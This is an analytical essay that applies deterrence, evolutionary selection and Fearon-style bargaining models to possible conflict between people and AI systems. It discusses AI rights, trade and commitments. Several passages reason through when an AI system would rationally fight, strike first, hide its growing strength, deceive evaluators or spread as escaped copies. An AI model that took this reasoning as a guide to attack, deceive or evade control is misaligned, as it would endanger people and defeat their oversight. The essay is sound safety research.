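Take a weak system with one chance in four of winning and F = 100. If people are certain to leave it alone after it gives way, it should fight only for a prize worth more than 300. If there is a 50% chance that they will switch it off anyway, the prize need only be worth more than 100. At 75% the threshold is zero, and above that the system should fight even when there is no prize, perhaps by striking before people are ready. A threat to shut down every such system regardless of its behavior could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Deterrence requires a believable assurance that people will leave the system alone if it does not attack, as well as a believable threat if it does.

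Improving a system's prospects after giving way may do more to prevent a fight than increasing the penalty for losing one. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of winning. A penalty of 10 for losing would apply in one fight out of ten, so it makes fighting worse by 1 point on average. A benefit of 10 that the system receives only if it gives way makes giving way better by 10 points. In general, if p is the system's chance of winning, such a benefit is 1/(1 − p) times as effective as a penalty of the same size. The town might offer the system extra electricity at night on condition that it leaves the line alone during the day.

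A reward that the system would keep after winning a fight restrains it no more than an equal penalty would, and less if the system has a backup. Unlike penalties, rewards can also give a system a reason to start disputes, if it expects to be rewarded for backing down. People also have to keep providing a reward that works, whereas they never have to carry out a threat that works.

### How far these predictions have support

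Most of the evidence comes from agents in conflict with one another, which makes it weak support for predictions about conflict with people.

| Prediction | Evidence from AI agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack more when a shared resource is scarce | DeepMind's agents shot more when apples were scarce; the effect in language models was slight | Partly tested |
| Agents with little future take greater risks | GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with deadlines, but their stories also differed | Partly tested |
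| Agents that are likelier to win attack for smaller prizes | Agents with much more sugar than a neighbour attacked more, but passed up nearly all profitable attacks | Partly tested |
| Copies with conflicting goals can fight | Every model fought in Anthropic's three-agent experiment | Tested in one setting |
| Backups make agents readier to fight | No experiment varies b alone | Untested |
| Misjudging strength causes fights | The three agents misjudged each other's intentions, which is a different mistake | Untested |
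| A threat of shutdown regardless of behaviour removes restraint | None | Untested |
| Rewards for giving way restrain strong agents more than penalties do | None | Untested |

DeepMind's apple game comes closest to testing backups, because an agent that was hit always returned. A shorter absence should work like a higher b and produce more shooting. The agents instead shot more when the absence was longer, but this does not refute the prediction, because a longer absence also raised V. A proper test would vary what the loser keeps while holding the winner's gain fixed.

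### What plays the part of fitness

The threshold predicts behaviour only if something makes contestants act as if they weighed V against F. Natural selection does this in animals, because those that fight at the wrong times leave fewer young. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply several evolutionary models to people and AI, and suggest that the Hawk–Dove game predicts a balance of strategies that depends on how damaging conflict is. But that balance arises only within a single population, so the formula V/C does not apply to people and AI.

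*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, the method of adjusting a model during training, as the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. The training score serves as fitness, and V, C and F influence behaviour only if they affect that score.

After training, people choose which systems to run, copy and modify, and these choices can also act as selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will make the most influential systems selfish. One company might tell its system never to break the law, while another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and rivals will copy it. Hendrycks expects deception and self-preservation to spread in the same way. He also expects AI generations to be so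 short that millions could pass in a human lifetime.

Selfishness here means behaviour that expands the influence of AI at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that a system that puts people out of work is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a human. The argument therefore does not depend on an aggressive motive, but some of the harm it covers is not conflict.

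Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for reaching extreme conclusions without a formal model. Researchers have since built models and run experiments. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was an altered version of a successful agent's.

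In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers were free, but each token of output cost one unit. At the start, the average agent used 309 tokens a round, for a net loss of 209 units, and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Prompts that discouraged agents from writing out their working came to dominate, including one that began "You are a silent calculator". Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10%. When the researchers instead replaced agents at random, accuracy did not fall, so the token price must have caused the drop.

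The agents did not know about the payments or the bankruptcies. Selection made them nearly useless to their customers without giving them a motive to be useless. The experiment is good evidence that selection can change a trait that nobody put a price on, at least in a simple market. The agents could not attack or even communicate with anyone, so the experiment does not show that selection produces aggression.

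### Selection against sharing with people

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, used evolutionary game theory and a simulation of AI farmers to study a case closer to conflict with people. Of 100 farms, 50 grew barley and 50 grew hops, so they had to trade to make beer. Each farmer, run by an OpenAI model, chose how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. A farmer that sent half its beer to people therefore expanded half as fast as one that kept everything. Each new farm inherited the written principles of the farmer that acquired it.

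All the farmers began with a principle to give people at least half, but over 100 rounds people received 14% of the beer. In a second version, the farmers also had a principle to refuse trade with partners that did not commit to sharing, and people received 22%. In a third, the farmers also refused partners that were not selective about their own partners. People's share rose to 27%, but the farmers rejected so many trades that the amount of beer people received did not increase significantly. By the last 20 rounds, people's share had fallen to about 6% in all three versions.

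Chassang's formulas help explain the collapse. In a population of only enforcers and selfish farmers, selfish farmers trade only with each other. If enforcers give away half their beer, they lose ground once selfish farmers exceed one third of the population. Enforcers lasted longer when they shared and refused trades only while they had a large majority, but such enforcers stop providing for people whenever they are outnumbered.

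This partly tests Hendrycks's prediction, because selection reduced what the agents gave people. But Chassang assumed that people had lost all control over production and could do nothing about it. The farmers also reproduced whole sets of principles when they expanded, but Chassang acknowledges that in a recent real attack by AI agents, ideas seem to have spread by persuasion.

Selection was less favourable to aggression when the other side could respond. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do badly if both try. A simulation then copied successful players until one attitude took over a population of 12. When the three attitudes started equally common, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the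 prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Even when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression took over less often than the 67% expected by chance. Aggression beat chance only when the simulation also reversed 10% of moves to mimic mistakes, and then in just three of 12 combinations of model and prompt, with a highest rate of 77%. These results count against a general rule that selection favours selfishness. They are less reassuring about people who cannot retaliate or refuse to trade, like those in Chassang's model.

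### Breeding, escape and evasion

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich responded to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but compare it to the breeding of domestic animals. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that companies, regulators and customers all want obedient, helpful systems, so selection currently works against selfishness. He agrees that systems could become dangerous if they escaped and reproduced without human supervision.

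In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do not. They are less confident that breeding is safe. Farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little effect on the farmer's control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might affect theirs. Boudry replies that decades of selecting better chess programs have not made them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can run commands on other people's computers.

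Breeders can also select the wrong trait by accident. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage gets. Fitness does not have to rise, because successors can be worse than their parents. But it approaches its maximum if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of systems like itself. Under these conditions, if deceiving the evaluators adds to fitness, selection favours deception as well as ability.

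For example, suppose one lineage has a real ability of 8, while another has a real ability of 6 but appears to have 9. If people allocate computing power by apparent ability, the deceptive lineage grows 12.5% relative to the honest one each generation. If they start at the same size, the deceptive lineage is more than three times as large after ten generations. Harris suggests judging systems by objective tasks instead of human impressions. That would remove this advantage, but the token price in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was also objective, and it still selected for wrong answers.

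Attempts to remove bad systems can have a similar effect. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, which kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In a contest model, the threat of punishment restrains an agent that can foresee it, but in a population under selection, punishment also changes which agents remain. If developers discard every system they catch lying, they keep the honest systems and the liars they didn't catch.

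Boudry accepts the comparison but expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. For copying to lead to evolution, copies must also inherit differences that affect how far they spread. No one has tested whether selection among escaped systems would favour attacks on people. If such a system spread to thousands of computers and its copies shared a goal, b would be close to 1 for each copy, and threatening to delete any one of them would have almost no deterrent effect.

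## Why humans and AIs might fight over what they could divide

Where threats fail to restrain an AI system, people could still offer it a share of what it wants. Fighting wastes resources both sides could use, so some division should usually leave both better off than war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that know this still go to war, and his answer also helps explain why people and AI systems might.

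### A division that beats war

Suppose that people and an AI system dispute a pot of resources worth 100. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war, and the winner takes the whole pot. Fighting uses up 10 points on each side, win or lose. War is then worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the AI and 70 − 10 = 60 to people, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives the AI between 20 and 40. In general, if p is the AI's chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are what the AI and people lose by fighting, all as shares of the pot, the AI's share can be anything between

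p − c₁ and p + c₂

This bargaining range is as wide as the total waste. If the AI is stronger, the range shifts in its favor but does not close, so strength does not by itself cause a war. With a 60% chance of winning, for example, the AI would get between 50 and 70.

Fearon points out that the range exists only if nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake. If people got satisfaction worth 25 points from fighting the AI, war would be worth 85 to them and 20 to the AI, and no split of 100 could satisfy both. An aggressive motive can therefore cause a war in this model if the satisfaction of fighting is worth more than what the war would waste, whereas competition for the pot can cause one only if something else also prevents a deal.

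A share of the pot may be useless if it is too small. An AI that needs at least 50 points of electricity to finish a computation gains nothing from 30. Fearon thinks governments can usually get around such problems with payments, deals on other issues or a lottery. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. If the AI had a 30% chance of winning a war, a lottery could give it the same chance of getting the whole pot without the waste of fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the real difficulty with indivisible prizes is trust, because the loser of the lottery could still start a war.

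### Disagreeing about who would win

Now suppose the AI believes its chance of winning is 60%, while people still believe it is 30%. The AI demands at least 50 and people offer at most 40, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates, here 30 points, is larger than the total waste, here 20.

The two sides could try to compare their evidence. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they can keep disagreeing only if they have secrets and a reason to keep them. Each side gets a better deal by seeming strong, which makes its claims hard to believe. Proving those claims can also weaken the side that makes them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians underestimated Japan's army. The Japanese government could not correct them simply by announcing how good its forces were, and explaining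 how it planned to win might have made it less likely to win. An AI whose strength depended on a flaw in the software that controls it would have the same problem, because people would fix the flaw once they saw it.

But better information does not always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. Two sides can also agree completely about their relative strength and still go to war if it is about to change.

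### Attacking before the other side grows stronger

In a two-period version of the example, each period has a pot of 100. Whoever wins a war in the first period gets both pots. The AI's chance of winning is 30% in the first period and 90% in the second, and both sides know this.

If people attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first pot of 100 and 20 from the second, because the AI could get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting in the second period. That totals 120, so people do better by attacking.

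Both sides would prefer a deal in which people took the first pot and 40 points of the second. People would get 140 instead of 130, and the AI would get 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from a war now. But once its chance of winning reached 90%, the AI would have no reason to settle for 60. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it.

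In this example, the humans attack out of fear, though the AI need not have threatened anyone or wanted a war. Fearon stresses that a declining power may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". This fear differs slightly from Hobbes's diffidence, which was fear of violence. An AI that foresaw the attack would have a reason to strike first, or to hide how quickly it was improving.

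A smaller shift in power might not lead to a fight. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise only to 50%, people could take the first pot and be sure of at least 40 points of the second, for a total of 140. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem.

A first strike can create such a shift at once. Suppose the AI wins 45% of the time if it attacks first, and 15% if people do. The AI will keep the peace only for a share of at least 35, and people only for a share of at least 75. Together they need 110, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this alone has caused many wars. In July 1914, European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived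 at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the temptation more often narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

### Goldstein's three causes

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He argues that three causes of war would be especially likely between these systems and humans: information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

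Information failures would be likely because nobody has fought such a war before, and scores on multiple-choice tests are poor evidence of who would win one. Some weapons would also work against only one side, such as a germ that kills people but does not damage data centres. If both sides were equally unsure, they would not disagree about their chances. But Goldstein suggests that AI systems and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that people who think of machines as obedient tools may assume they cannot lose. Both mistakes would be irrational under Fearon's strict definition, but real opponents may not meet that standard.

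Power shifts would be likely because AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and can help build their own successors. Some disputes would also be about power itself, such as whether an AI must accept an off switch or may improve itself, and their outcomes would make the AI weaker or stronger in every later dispute. Goldstein compares these to the dispute over the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where holding the high ground gave a military advantage.

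A focal point is a solution that stands out, so people can settle on it without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points help limit wars. An army may stop at a coastline, or hold back its poison gas, because it expects the enemy to do the same. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit a war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side benefits from holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same. But an AI might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

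A lack of focal points better explains how a war could become total than why it would start. In Fearon's model, the more destructive the two sides expect a war to be, the wider the range of deals they both prefer to fighting.

Goldstein proposes remedies that address these causes. Better tests of AI abilities, research into how models work internally, and war games could reduce disagreement about each side's strength. Limits on how fast AI improves could reduce shifts in power. To create focal points, developers could keep military and civilian AI systems separate, governments could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or the two sides could publish a list that treats each human city as equivalent to a particular cluster of computers. He also suggests more trade between people and AI systems, and a role for AI systems in democratic government.

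Some of these remedies could backfire if used alone. If an accurate test showed people that an AI's chance of winning would soon reach 90%, they would have a reason to attack, so better tests are safer when combined with limits on the AI's growth. A territory would give AI systems something to lose, but also somewhere to build up their strength.

### A game in which trade replaces war

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib also examined how the law affects these incentives. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems are currently property. A company whose system has unwanted goals benefits from shutting it down or retraining it, and either would stop the system from achieving those goals. In the paper's game, each side can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The AI's payoff is listed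 first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. This can happen even if neither side hates the other. But Salib and Goldstein give the attacker a large advantage, and Fearon thought such an advantage was rarely decisive between states. They also chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, so the game does not establish that conflict is the likely outcome.

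Giving an AI a right not to be deleted might not prevent a fight, because people would be better off breaking that promise and the AI might doubt they would keep it. Under such a right, people would still make the AI work for them, but they would give up part of the 5,000 they could gain by attacking it while it was passive. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting back, and people would prefer this deal to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 to share, but not if an attack on a passive AI gained only 3,999, because the two sides need more than 4,000 between them.

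Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine, for example. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, since there would be nobody left to sue, but courts can enforce small trades. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking.

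Fearon warned that repeated dealings cannot protect the gunslingers, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's solution is to make the other side worth more as a trading partner than everything an attacker could seize from it. This might work, but their calculation ignores that later trades may count for less. They say that including this would generally just mean more trades were needed, but adding trades may not be enough. If each trade is worth 3 and has a 0.1% chance of being the last, even an open-ended series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000 on average, less than the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is worth more than an attack only if that chance is below 0.06%.

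The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much the attacker has already earned. If it could keep those earnings, it would compare the 5,000 only with what it expected to earn from future trades. Even after a million peaceful trades, peace would then depend on the attacker expecting at least 1,667 more trades.

Valuable trade also doesn't remove the danger that each side will attack out of fear of the other. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. It should trade only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to trade as well. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, as evidence that people intend to cooperate.

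### When trade would stop protecting people

The game treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with identical goals would act as one if they could coordinate. But copies can have conflicting goals, like the three Claude agents that sabotaged each other, and a deal with one AI system might not bind the rest. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think differently from one another, so that it is harder for them to combine against people. But this could also leave no one able to make a deal for all of them.

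People also have differing interests. A company that shuts down an AI system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The company might therefore start a fight that people as a whole would rather avoid, much as dominant mongooses lead their groups into battles that harm other members. Fearon considers wars in which leaders benefit and others suffer very important, but he leaves them out of his model.

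A very powerful AI would have little reason to bargain. If it had a 99% chance of winning and lost only 1 point by fighting, it would accept no less than 98 of the 100 points. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with almost nothing. Goldstein accepts that bargaining models do not apply to an AI far stronger than people, just as they do not apply to people stepping on anthills. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would make no difference to such an AI.

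Rights might also help an AI become that strong, since a system that owns property can buy more chips. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict, though they acknowledge that people might then face a much stronger opponent. Rights could also bring a conflict forward. In the two-period example, suppose the AI's chance of winning would rise to 50% without rights and 90% with them. Granting the rights would then give people a reason to attack immediately. Trade could make up for this by enlarging the second pot, but the pot would have to more than double before people could do better by keeping the peace.

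To prevent such a power shift, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and they might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. They would also have no right to reproduce and no broad privacy rights. A system that broke the rules could lose money or be barred from some kinds of business, but these penalties would not deter a system with no property or contracts to lose.

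Finally, people would need to keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI systems became better at every job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 in earnings by doing them, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

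This argument fails if people use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without specialised AI chips, but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take it all and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI system and a town that share an overloaded power line are competing for energy in this way. More power stations would help, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might even develop fusion reactors, but until the supply grows, a contract would be weak protection for the town.

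### Commitments that prevent or cause fights

If the AI in the two-period example could bind itself to take no more than 60 points of the second pot, people would have no reason to attack. Anger can make a person's threats believable, but an AI might be able to make both threats and promises that others could check. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Anthony DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how two AI systems might use such commitments.

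Before Alice and Bob bargain, each can commit to a rule for what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. They then learn each other's rules and bargain. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, as when Alice demands 50% and Bob demands 70%, each does what their rule prescribes for failed talks, which may be to fight. A rule can also depend on the other side's rule. For example, Alice could commit to demanding everything if Bob would provably give in, and to insisting on at least half otherwise.

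Commitments of this kind could cause a war that neither side wanted. In the original example, both sides prefer any share for the AI between 20 and 40 to fighting. But if the AI binds itself to accept no less than 35, and people bind themselves to give no more than 25, they fight. This can happen even if both sides know each other's strength exactly and neither breaks a promise. If only the AI can bind itself, it could demand 39, and people would do best to accept the remaining 61, one point more than they could expect from a war. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early and demand a lot.

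One defence is to avoid learning what the other side has committed to. A commitment puts no pressure on an opponent that does not know about it, so the other side has less reason to make one. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because both sides may try it. Each side can also keep its opening demand separate from a rule for renegotiating if the demands clash. In the example, both sides could agree in advance that the AI would then get 30. A fixed figure is safer than splitting the difference, which would reward each side for making a more extreme demand.

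DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that neither side has secrets. It also covers two AI systems, whereas people and an AI would commit themselves in very different ways. If researchers learned to read commitments from an AI's internal workings, people could check the AI's promises. But the AI would have no comparable way to check whether a future parliament would respect contracts made with it, and it might attack because it did not trust people to keep the deal.
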